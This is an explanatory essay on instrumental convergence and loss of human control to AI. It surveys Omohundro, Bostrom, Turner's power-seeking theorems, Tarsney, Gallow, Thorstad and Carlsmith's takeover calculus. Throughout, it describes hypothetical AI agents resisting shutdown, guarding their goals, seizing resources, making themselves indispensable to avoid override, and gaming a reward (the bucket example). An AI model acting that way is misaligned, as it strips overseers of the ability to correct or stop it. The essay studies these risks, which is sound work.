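# Instrumental convergence, competitive pressure and the loss of human control to AI: the argument and the proposed remedies

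## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that the same intermediate steps, including gaining power, are useful for many different goals. It is one half of an argument that people could lose control over their future to artificial intelligence (AI). The other half is that companies and states afraid of falling behind their competitors may release powerful AI systems before they know how to control them, and may hand those systems decisions that people used to make.

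Experts disagree widely about how seriously to take this. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) points to the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, a leading prize in computing. Yann LeCun has called the idea of an existential threat from AI "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton take it seriously. Vague vocabulary makes the dispute harder to settle. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that even long treatments of "loss of control" often fail to establish what control is and what people would be losing.

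### Agents, goals and misalignment

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over many steps towards a goal. For example, a program is an agent if it tries to book a venue by comparing prices, writing to the owners and changing its plan when the best hall is full, but not if it only translates a sentence on request. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, counts a system as a planner if it chooses actions that serve its objectives by using a model of the world, meaning some representation of which actions lead to which outcomes. A thermostat does not meet this definition, and neither does a language model that writes an excellent business plan only because somebody asked for one, since it does not use the plan to choose its own actions.

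AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, meets this condition but threatens nobody, because it models only the game. Carlsmith therefore adds two conditions for the systems that worry him. They must outperform the best people at tasks that bring real power, such as research, hacking, persuasion or military strategy, and they must understand what they could do with more power over people. To count as a planner, a system need only behave enough like one for observers to predict its actions, as they would predict those of a traveller who has bought a ticket. Carlsmith does not require consciousness or hostility.

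An agent values a final goal for its own sake and pursues an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. For someone who wants to see San Francisco, seeing the city is the final goal, and earning money and buying a plane ticket are instrumental goals. Money would also help someone who wants to win an election or cure a disease. "Convergence" refers to this overlap in instrumental goals among agents with different final goals.

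Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. It is distinct from incompetence. If a trading program tries to make money and loses it on a bad forecast, Carlsmith regards the program as mistaken but not misaligned. He compares this distinction to the difference between an employee who gives a poor presentation and one who steals from the company. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a small laboratory experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent could still navigate but pursued the wrong goal, ignoring the coin and going to the old spot.

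Misalignment also comes in degrees, and most of them are harmless. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, imagines a system that cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. Such a system would be misaligned, but nobody would worry about it. Evidence that a system is misaligned therefore falls far short of showing that it is dangerous.

### Power and disempowerment

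In this debate, power means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money, computing capacity, political office and control of a useful technology are all forms of power in this sense. Philosophers call it "power-to" and distinguish it from "power-over", the ability to make somebody do what they would not otherwise have done.

Instrumental convergence is a thesis about power-to, and as Bales points out, one party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. For example, a researcher who cures a cancer becomes rich, and the patients gain years in which to do things. Power-over, by contrast, is always held over someone. Inferring that people will lose power simply because AI agents will gain it confuses the two meanings. The inference needs a further claim, for instance that the agents would take resources people need, or would control people in order to use their labour or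 stop them from interfering.

Human disempowerment is a large and lasting loss of people's ability to shape their societies and their own lives. Bales separates three kinds:

- Domination is illegitimate power over people. The word "illegitimate" matters. A basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where has power over the players, but uses it with their consent and for their good, and does not disempower them.
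- Incapacitation is the loss of the capacity to build a decent life: to find food and shelter, form friendships, do something worthwhile.
- Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Incapacitation can occur without direct power-over. If AI systems bought up most of the land and energy, people might be unable to feed themselves even though no system had ever given them an order. Bales also imagines AI systems that leave the Earth to us and build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People on Earth live well and govern themselves, but they have no say in most of what happens. He calls this disenfranchisement and leaves it somewhat open whether "disempowerment" is the right word for it.

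Extinction is a separate outcome from disenfranchisement. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that people could permanently lose their influence while surviving and even prospering. They also argue that extinction needs a separate argument, since populations live far apart in differing circumstances and may still be able to adapt in some ways after a severe disruption. The two outcomes are still linked. People who care whether humanity continues now make many decisions, which helps protect us from extinction, and disenfranchisement would remove that protection.

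Disempowerment is different from unemployment. If machines did all the work but voters still set taxes and could vote out the government, people would have lost their jobs but kept control. Bengio and colleagues treat labour market effects and loss of control as separate risks. Mass unemployment could still cause disempowerment. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work.

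A coup by people who use AI is harder to classify. It would leave nearly everyone dominated, so the definition fits for them. But humanity as a species would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because even a lone dictator's decisions are a human influence on events. The argument here is about losing power to AI systems, or to institutions that run on them, whereas a coup is caused by someone's ambition and carried out with AI that follows instructions.

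*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with AI assistants, uses "disempowerment" for something much smaller. It examines "situational disempowerment", as when a user comes away from a chat believing that a forest full of endangered species is degraded scrubland. A single episode like that is far from a large and lasting loss.

### Three test cases

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they observe that losing control at a low level need not mean losing it at a higher one. A driver who follows a navigation app illustrates the difference. The app picks every turn and gets him to use streets he would never have chosen, which is literally power-over. He is still not disempowered, because he lets the app choose the turns to reach a destination he chose, and he can ignore an instruction or switch the app off.

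The off switch is less useful, though, if he has forgotten how to find his way. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study of this kind of skill loss, in which doctors who had worked with AI for several months became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without it.

The next case is a shareholder who leaves every business decision to a manager but can dismiss that manager. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that delegation alone is not disempowerment while people keep effective decision rights, the option of a replacement and institutions that can revise the arrangement. By that test the shareholder is still in charge, provided the power to dismiss the manager is effective. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, describes corporate boards that try to overrule their AI systems and see the share price plummet because the AI had the better strategy. These boards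 still have the formal right to overrule the AI, but using it is ruinous. If most companies in an economy were in that position, rather than just one, their owners' control would be largely nominal.

The last case is a population that is healthy and rich but can no longer change how it is governed. Elections take place, but no result alters what the state does. This counts as disempowerment despite the prosperity, because these people have no way to correct the system if it stops serving them. Unlike the shareholder, who could take the decisions back at some loss, they cannot take them back at all. The case is one of disenfranchisement without incapacitation, close to what Kulveit and colleagues call "relative disempowerment".

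A reader can accept that humanity would lose power to AI and still question whether this would be a catastrophe. 80,000 Hours grants that some versions might look like a utopia run by benevolent machines. Carlsmith treats the claim that disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as a separate premise.

### The five premises

The argument grew in pieces. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AI systems of very different designs would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the instrumental convergence thesis its best-known wording in 2012. The following year Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a model of a race in which competing teams skimp on safety to finish first. Carlsmith set out the case for an AI takeover premise by premise in 2021, and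 in January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues described how people could lose their influence with no takeover at all. Put together, the pieces come to five premises:

1. Power is useful for many different final goals.
2. Some of the AI agents that people deploy will seek power to a dangerous degree.
3. Competition leads developers to deploy such agents before they can control them adequately.
4. Competition leads organisations to replace human decisions with AI decisions, even where the AI follows its instructions.
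5. The resulting loss of human power is large and hard to reverse.

Thorstad's case against the takeover argument rests on the difference between the first two claims, which are easy to confuse. He argues that even if power would help an agent, it does not follow that the agent will pursue it, let alone to the point of disempowering humanity.

Competition has a larger place in this list than in some earlier versions of the argument. Carlsmith has a premise about "strong incentives" to build capable agents. In *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that incentives and coordination problems will lead someone to build AI able to disempower humanity if it can be built. Premise 3 differs somewhat from both because it is about releasing agents too early, and premise 4 differs from all three because it applies to AI that works as intended.

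### Two routes to the same loss

Takeover is disempowerment by AI agents that seize power against human wishes. It needs premises 1, 2, 3 and 5: power has to be useful, some agents have to seek it on a dangerous scale, developers have to release those agents without adequate control, and people have to be unable to undo the result. Premise 3 is the least strict requirement, because a developer with no rivals could also release a dangerous agent by misjudgement. Competition is a reason to expect that mistake even from people who see the danger.

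When Carlsmith made his report public in 2021, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe by this route at about 5% by 2070. A year later, he raised it to more than 10%. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable. It also excludes the other route to human disempowerment.

Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence as institutions come to need people less, without anyone seizing power. The argument for it needs only premises 4 and 5. Suppose a firm lets AI systems choose its suppliers and set its prices, and they do exactly what the managers ask. If the firm does better than rivals who keep people in charge of those decisions, the rivals have to follow or lose business. If this happens across companies and ministries, people may end up with little influence, even though no AI system sought power or disobeyed. Bengio and colleagues make a similar distinction between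 "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, and "passive" loss, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily that they gradually lose control.

If instrumental convergence turned out to be false, humans could still lose control gradually, but not through an AI takeover. Evidence that AI systems are aligned might even make gradual loss more likely, since organisations hand more decisions to systems they trust. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) lists both strong trust in AI decisions and competitive pressure as causes of passive loss of control.

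Both routes assume that the loss of control is hard to reverse, but each also needs its own argument for that premise. After a takeover, capable agents would be working to keep what they had taken. In the gradual case there may be no opponent, and reversal would be hard because people had lost the economic and political influence they needed to change course. That is a claim about institutions, so evidence about how AI agents behave in tests can do little to settle it.

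The routes are connected, however. Bales lists claims that, if true, would help AI agents gain power, and one is that people will voluntarily hand them a great deal of it. Premise 4 gives a reason why people would. If people had already handed most economic decisions to obedient AI, fewer of them would be in a position to notice or stop a system that was not obedient.

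## Why agents with different goals might all seek power

Premise 1, that power is useful for many different final goals, goes back to Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), which argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully. He claimed that advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that appear unless designers deliberately counteract them. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference presentation on the paper, gives the example of a robot built only to play chess. Unless its designers were very careful, the robot would resist being unplugged, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, like "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

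Omohundro expected advanced systems to reason consistently enough for this because inconsistency wastes resources. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, burning fuel without ending up better off. A system that could rewrite its own software would have a reason to remove such faults. The more of them it removed, the closer it would come to the rational agent of economic theory, which always takes the action with the best expected result by its own standards.

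Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, defines an instrumental value as convergent if attaining it would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values, an inference Thorstad disputes. Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that willpower might resist. For example, most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

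### Survival, stable goals and resources

Self-preservation is useful to almost any agent whose goal lies in the future. A chess robot can't play chess once it is switched off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it places no value on its own existence. One exception is an agent whose goal is to turn itself off, but Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, calls such goals "perverse" and considers them irrelevant to most real systems. Bostrom adds that software which can copy itself may place little value on any particular copy, as long as some copy keeps pursuing the goal.

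This makes goal preservation more basic than survival for such agents. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) again uses the example of the chess robot, which would resist being changed to value checkers too because it would then play less chess. Bostrom lists several exceptions to goal preservation as well. An agent might adopt keeping its promises as a new final goal, and let others verify the change, so that they would trust it enough to make deals. People also knowingly change their final goals, as when a couple who do not much like children decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake.

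*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has, but an agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, and so is not failing to serve any of its goals. This is a good reason not to call the agent irrational, but it seems a weaker reason to expect agents to let their goals change, because an agent that compares possible futures by its present goal would see beforehand that the change leads to less of what it now values.

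The third case is resource acquisition. Matter, energy and computing capacity help with nearly any project, and Bostrom argues that even a modest goal may leave an agent wanting more of them. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use extra resources to keep checking that there are 32 and that they meet the specification. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent has a reason to continue as long as checking has no drawback and no other action would serve its goal better.

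Bostrom's argument for unlimited acquisition concerns a superintelligence, an agent far more capable than any human, that has no serious rivals and has the technology to expand easily. He accepts that an agent without such technology, or one competing with others of similar strength, may find that acquiring more is not worth the effort. Intelligence, which is also on his list of convergent values, may not always be worth having more of either. The sea squirt larva swims about until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain, which it now needs less.

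### Intelligence does not fix final goals

Bostrom pairs instrumental convergence with a second claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent could in principle have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system could excel at all three and use them only to calculate the decimals of pi.

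Bostrom uses the orthogonality thesis to argue against the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would see what is worth wanting and want it. The thesis could hold even if there are moral facts and a fully rational being would act on them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way but is indifferent to any that fall on a Tuesday. This man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner, and that skill is what would make an AI agent powerful.

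Orthogonality is a claim about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, not which are likely. It leaves open whether developers will find it easy to give AI agents good goals and does not imply that those goals will be random. It is also independent of instrumental convergence. Convergence could hold without orthogonality, because even if every highly intelligent agent were kind, money and energy would still help it do good. Orthogonality could also hold without convergence if intelligent agents had all sorts of final goals but shared no useful intermediate steps. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that even if there are no restrictions on the goals of intelligent agents, Bostrom's conclusion still requires an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

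### A theorem about keeping options open

Bostrom's definition also leaves "a wide range of final goals" vague. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, replaced the phrase with something they could count. They worked with Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical framework for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards.

In this setting the world is a finite list of states. In each state the agent can take certain actions, and each action leads to another state, either with certainty or with a given probability. A reward function assigns a number to every state and represents the agent's final goal. For example, if the agent gets 1 in any state where it is playing chess and 0 in every other state, its goal is to play chess. A policy is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each state.

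The agent adds up its rewards over time but gives less weight to later ones. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γ^t, where γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value if γ is 0.9, but only about 0.1% if γ is 0.5. An agent with γ close to 1 is therefore patient. The value of a state s, written V(s, γ), is the largest discounted total the agent can collect from there under any policy, and an optimal policy is one that achieves this total.

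Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from it. To calculate it, one draws reward functions at random, works out how well the agent could do under each, and averages the results:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for the state the agent is already in, because the agent can no longer change it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts a total over all future steps into an amount per step. Without this factor, the totals would grow without limit as γ approached 1.

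Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A permanently shut-down agent stays in one state forever, and that state's reward averages 1/2, so the agent's power is 1/2. An agent that can settle in either of two states will take the better one, whose reward averages 2/3. With three states to choose from, the average is 3/4. Power rises with the number of options, though each extra option adds less.

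These figures depend on the distribution from which the reward functions are drawn. If every function in it rewards being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. Turner and colleagues avoided this dependence by taking a reward function and shuffling its values among the states in every possible way, with each shuffle producing a reward function. By their definition, one action is at least as good as another for "most" reward functions if, whatever function the shuffling starts from, it is the better action under at least as many shuffles as the other.

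A small example shows why staying on is usually the better choice. A patient agent can either shut down permanently or enter a corridor that leads to three rooms, in any of which it can stay forever. The rewards for the four end states are 10, 6, 3 and 0 in some order. Because the agent is patient, the short time in the corridor makes no difference, and its best choice is the one that leads to the state worth 10. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. Shutdown is worth 10 in six of them, so staying on is best in the other 18, or three-quarters of the total.

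The exact rewards do not matter as long as all four differ. Whenever shutdown has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of any of the three rooms produces a reward function that favours staying on. With 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in 1% of the possible ways to assign the rewards.

The tendency to stay on depends on the agent's patience. An agent with γ = 0 looks only one step ahead, so it compares shutdown with the corridor and ignores the rooms beyond. Each of the two has the higher reward in half of all relabellings, so the tendency disappears.

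### What the theorem covers

For patient agents, the general theorem covers choices between two options where the long-run possibilities under one include a relabelled copy of those under the other, and the two sets do not overlap. The choice between shutting down and staying on usually meets these conditions, because shutdown is a single state the agent cannot leave. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score, make it best for a patient player to avoid the nearest ghost. The result is weaker for other states. A patient robot will tend not to stay forever in one particular spot in a room, but it may well pass through that spot.

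If the two sides overlap, the more powerful option can be the worse choice. Turner and colleagues give an example in which a path with a power of 3/4 leads to three end states, while a path with a power of 2/3 reaches two of those three more directly. When rewards are drawn at random, the more powerful path is best only a third of the time. So it is not true by definition that optimal agents seek power, and the theorem does not apply to every choice.

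Turner and colleagues say they have not proved that superintelligent agents will seek power. Their proofs concern optimal behaviour in finite environments, while trained systems are rarely optimal and, in most real tasks, cannot observe the whole situation. They conjecture that patient agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. Their method also gives equal weight to every relabelling of a reward function, although designers usually try to choose a good one. Thorstad objects that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them.

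### Power without a stream of rewards

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), the philosopher Christian Tarsney seeks a result that assumes less about goals and environments. He uses decision trees, which are branching diagrams where the agent chooses the branch at some forks and chance does at others, with fixed probabilities. Every path ends in a final outcome, and there are no step-by-step rewards or discounting. A utility function gives each outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent chooses the branches with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. Tarsney assumes that agents behave this way, but he is sceptical of the argument, which Omohundro had used, that advanced agents must come to do so because inconsistent ones lose resources.

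Tarsney draws an agent's utility function at random to represent ignorance about its final goals. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must not change how likely a function is, and the draw must not rule out any region of possible functions. Functions that rate every outcome equally must have probability zero, so the agent almost certainly cares about something. He leaves the draw otherwise unspecified.

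Power in this framework is the range of "lotteries" (assignments of probabilities to outcomes) that an agent can bring about. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to go right than left if the right-hand branch offers every lottery that the left-hand branch does and at least one more. If the right-hand branch widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to go right, and would even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to do so. Money might come close to meeting this stronger condition, since it can improve the odds of success at whatever the agent tries.

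Survival fits the framework with a little idealisation. A surviving agent can choose to do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, so survival leaves open whatever destruction would have led to and usually more. Information fits for a similar reason. An agent that learns something without giving anything up can always act as if it had not learned it.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, also tests the thesis with randomly selected desires, and is less convinced by it. He warns that it is easy to make power useful by definition, for example by defining it as the ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Gallow finds some bias towards preserving one's desires and towards choices that leave more choices later, but he gives no better than even odds that an agent will favour its own survival. Tarsney's case for survival depends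 on the idealisation that an agent can reproduce the results of its own destruction by doing nothing. This fails if the agent cares whether it is running, or if other people would react differently to its destruction than to its idleness.

### Why power cannot rank every pair of options

In real choices, one option seldom includes everything the other offers. Taking a job in one city, for example, usually means turning down a job in another. Tarsney proves that when goals are this uncertain, no single measure of power can predict which option an agent would choose from every possible pair.

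His proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. With a veto, the agent rules out one outcome and the other three become equally likely. With a boost, it picks one outcome and makes it three times as likely as each of the others, so the chosen outcome has a probability of 1/2 and the rest have 1/6 each. Which is better depends on how demanding the agent is:

| Agent | Expected utility with the veto | Expected utility with the boost |
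|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easy-to-please agent prefers the veto because it wants protection against its one bad outcome. The hard-to-please agent wants its one good outcome to be likely, so it prefers the boost. Which option most agents would choose therefore depends on which kind of agent is more common. An observer who knows that power is useful would still need to know something about how the agents came by their goals to predict the choice.

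### When almost any outcome is within reach

The difficulty shrinks as the available power grows. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power could choose its favourite outcome, so no other position can be better for it, whether it is easy or hard to please. Absolute power is an idealisation, but small changes in what an agent can do make only small changes in expected utility, so the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is nearly as attractive.

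Instrumental convergence predicts more about an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power than about one that lives among rivals of similar strength. Today, even the most powerful people cannot hope for near-absolute power, and trying to get it is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life. Bostrom makes a similar point about rivals. An AI agent that runs a company's accounts has little to gain from a bid for control that would almost certainly fail. The same reasoning could favour a bid by a later agent far more capable than everyone around it, though Tarsney notes that such an agent might still decline if its prospects were already very good or the bid required a very large sacrifice.

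Bales's point that one party can gain power without another losing any applies even to absolute power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any one of them could get any topping by asking for it. Each therefore has absolute power over the order. Once people want different things and stop deferring, one person has the power to get an outcome only if the others can't prevent it. Tarsney leaves open exactly when gaining power means taking it from others. He also does not claim that real AI agents will have random goals, since training might reliably give them goals that make them uninterested in power.

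### Convergence depends on how an agent chooses

The agents discussed so far have all been ideal maximisers. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) examines agents that choose in other ways. In one example, Pac-Man can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and get a cherry or an apple. One player picks whichever of the three outcomes has the highest utility, another picks an outcome at random, and a third is given a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1. All three tend to survive, unlike a "stubborn" player that goes to the ghost whatever its settings.

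Turner and Tadepalli call the first three players "retargetable" because whenever a player's settings lead it to choose death over survival, some change to those settings would reverse the choice. If every setting that favours death has n variants of its own that favour survival, then at least n times as many settings favour survival as favour death. In the corridor example, n is 3. The result does not require the agent to be optimal, which removes a main limit of the earlier theorem. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, because people want AI they can direct at many different tasks. They also caution that although a reward function shapes a system during training, the system will not necessarily go on to pursue that reward.

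The stubborn player faces the same ghost and the same fruit as the others. Instrumental convergence therefore depends on how an agent gets from its goals to its actions, as well as on the layout of the world. An agent that accepted shutdown whatever its task was would be stubborn in this way, and adding more rooms to the corridor would not change its choice. This does not show that developers can reliably build such an agent.

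People who worry about AI sometimes use much the same words to defend a different claim, which is that most plans that would succeed at a very ambitious task are dangerous. Instrumental convergence is about the steps that many goals have in common, whereas this claim is about the many plans that would achieve a single goal. Suppose twenty plans would produce a new vaccine within a month, and nineteen of them involve seizing other people's laboratories. Most of the successful plans are then dangerous, but we can't infer from this what agents with other goals would do.

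Whether an agent given this task will seize a laboratory depends on how it chooses among the available plans. If it cares only about the chance of success, it may well do so. If it rejects every plan that involves theft, it will use the twentieth plan, even if that plan is less likely to work. The available plans determine how much rejecting theft would lower its chance of success.

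## Whether useful power leads to catastrophic power-seeking

Premise 2 holds that some of the AI agents people deploy will seek power to a dangerous degree. Thorstad argues that nobody has given good reason to believe this, because the usefulness of power is only the weakest of three claims:

1. Power would help achieve many different final goals.
2. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power.
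3. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

He illustrates the gap between claims 1 and 2 with the example of robbing a bank. Money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Claim 1 is about individual goals, while claim 2 is about agents, which may have several goals and refuse to sacrifice all the others to one.

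Claim 3 also depends on how far an agent would go to gain power. Most people want their monthly pay, far fewer would rob a bank for money, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Thorstad thinks this is partly because people expect to fail, but also because most find world domination unappealing. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that states can seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

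The example of states is harder to interpret than the bank robbery. A state may spare its neighbours because it cares about their people, or because it might lose the war. In the robbery example, Thorstad rules out fear of failure by assuming that he would get away with it. This matters because an AI that held back only because it expected to fail would stop holding back once its chances improved.

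### How severe the misalignment would have to be

A misaligned agent might lack Thorstad's scruples. But since a slightly misaligned agent could be harmless, he asks what kind of misalignment would lead to catastrophe. He suggests that the agent might give far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people, or might value something else so highly that achievable progress towards it would outweigh that harm.

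Developers could create such an agent by rewarding the wrong thing. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of tomatoes that looked unwatered, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a far more capable system whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives everyone tumours to run its medical trials faster.

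Thorstad doubts that a superintelligent system would understand its instructions so crudely. When he put a version of Russell's scenario to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, it rejected the plan and gave moral reasons. He also expects goals to go wrong in fewer ways as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations.

However, GPT-4o's answer is weak evidence of how an agent would behave. A model that can recognise the right answer when asked directly might not act on it when working alone on a long task.

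### Objections to the shutdown theorem

Thorstad objects to using the theorem by Turner and colleagues to support claim 3. The theorem says that for most relabellings of its goals, a patient agent does better by staying on, so it is about shutdown rather than the disempowerment of humanity. If an agent were already trying to disempower people, the theorem would help explain why they could not simply switch it off, but it gives no reason to think an agent would try to disempower them. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that agents would gather resources at others' expense, and Thorstad finds little argument for this. Power in their sense means being well placed to pursue one's goals, which might be to help humanity or save the whales.

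*The Veto Variable* suggests a link between avoiding shutdown and gaining power over people. As long as people can override an agent, they may revoke its goal. An agent that is certain of its goal and sees no value in correction therefore has an incentive to make an override less likely. It could do this without hurting anyone, for instance by making itself indispensable or influencing the few people who hold the override, so concern for human welfare might not prevent it. The paper does not predict that an agent would act on this incentive, because the argument does not establish how strong the incentive is compared with the agent's other reasons.

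Thorstad next objects that developers could remove the threat by design. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that an agent can move around in but never leave. Each state stands for something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose the patient agent whose corridor leads to three rooms has 99 sheep-counting states instead of shutdown. If all the rewards differ, the best of the 102 end states is in Dreamland in 99 of 102 relabellings, or about 97%. The agent should now count sheep forever, by the same reasoning that predicted it would avoid shutdown.

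If this prediction is right, developers have an easy solution. If it is wrong because a sophisticated agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then counting states is a poor guide to what agents will do, both here and in the shutdown case. A defender of the theorem could answer that the outside world, unlike Dreamland, varies in ways that matter to many goals. That is plausible, but it requires an assumption about agents' goals of the kind that counting relabellings was meant to avoid.

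The last objection is that the share of relabellings that favour an action does not show how likely an agent is to choose it. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would prefer to rob her. If the list also includes blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, helping is best in only a quarter of the ways to assign the four values. But adding crimes to the list does not make him more likely to commit one. Similarly, he argues that an AI agent could reliably conclude that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity, even if its moral learning and training data are imperfect.

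How reassuring this is depends on how tightly training controls an agent's goals. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), whose argument *The Veto Variable* summarises, consider only goals compatible with an agent's training and argue that an agent that has learned such a goal is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. This partly answers Thorstad, because it concerns goals that training could have produced rather than arbitrary relabellings. It is a theoretical argument, though, not an experiment on trained systems.

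### Random goals and the cost of getting power

An agent with random goals might not seek power, even if power would help it achieve them. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the agent must give up, the chance of success and the alternatives. An agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to gather resources first, because that would delay the delivery.

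Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly drawn desires and asks which option it is most likely to choose. In a one-off choice between two options, it is equally likely to choose either. When there are more than two, he finds that it is more likely to choose those that leave less to chance. An uncertain option mixes good and bad outcomes, so it is less likely than an option with a certain outcome to be the best or the worst available.

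This bias does not clearly favour getting rid of people. A world without them might be more predictable, but the result of attacking them would depend on their response, which could be very hard to predict. Gallow also finds a bias towards having more choices later, which is easy to mistake for a bias towards survival. He uses Russian roulette to show the difference.

Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives the round, it faces the same choice again. Only one plan starts with the safe option, while many start with playing a round and differ in what the agent does afterwards. If the agent's desires are random and it commits to a whole plan at the outset, it is therefore much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

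A bias also need not make any particular action likely. Gallow says that if he had to pick a number between one and one billion, he would be more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still unlikely to pick 500,000,000. Similarly, an agent could be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening without being likely to do either.

Tarsney's results for random goals are more favourable to instrumental convergence than Gallow's, largely because Tarsney assumes that agents care only about final outcomes. Two routes can then lead to the same outcome, so one option can offer every outcome that another does and more. Gallow lets agents care about the route as well, which makes the route part of the outcome, so no option can include everything that another offers. For example, an agent that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to seize more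 computers, even if they would let it calculate faster later.

Gallow concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis is "mostly false", though it contains some truth. Tarsney points out that Gallow's and Thorstad's arguments are mainly negative. They find a lack of support for the claim that AI agents will seek power in dangerous ways, but they don't show that the agents won't.

### What an agent stands to gain and lose

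Carlsmith has since set out a framework that accounts for these drawbacks. For an agent to rationally attempt a takeover, it must be able to make and carry out plans, and a takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period. For example, a takeover would not help an agent that has five minutes to fetch a coffee if it cannot take over the world in that time.

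An agent that meets these conditions still has to compare a takeover with its best alternative. Let B be the value it places on that alternative, S the value of the world after a successful takeover and F the value of a failed attempt. Let C be the cost, in the agent's own terms, of what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing. If the chance of success is p, the attempt is worthwhile when

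p × (S − C) + (1 − p) × F > B

Suppose S is 100, F is 0 and the agent has no objection to the methods, so C is also 0. If its best alternative is worth 90, the agent will attempt a takeover only if the chance of success is above 90%, but if the alternative is worth 20, any chance above 20% is enough. If the agent dislikes the methods enough to make C 15 and its alternative is worth 90, it will not attempt a takeover even if success is certain, because success would be worth only 85.

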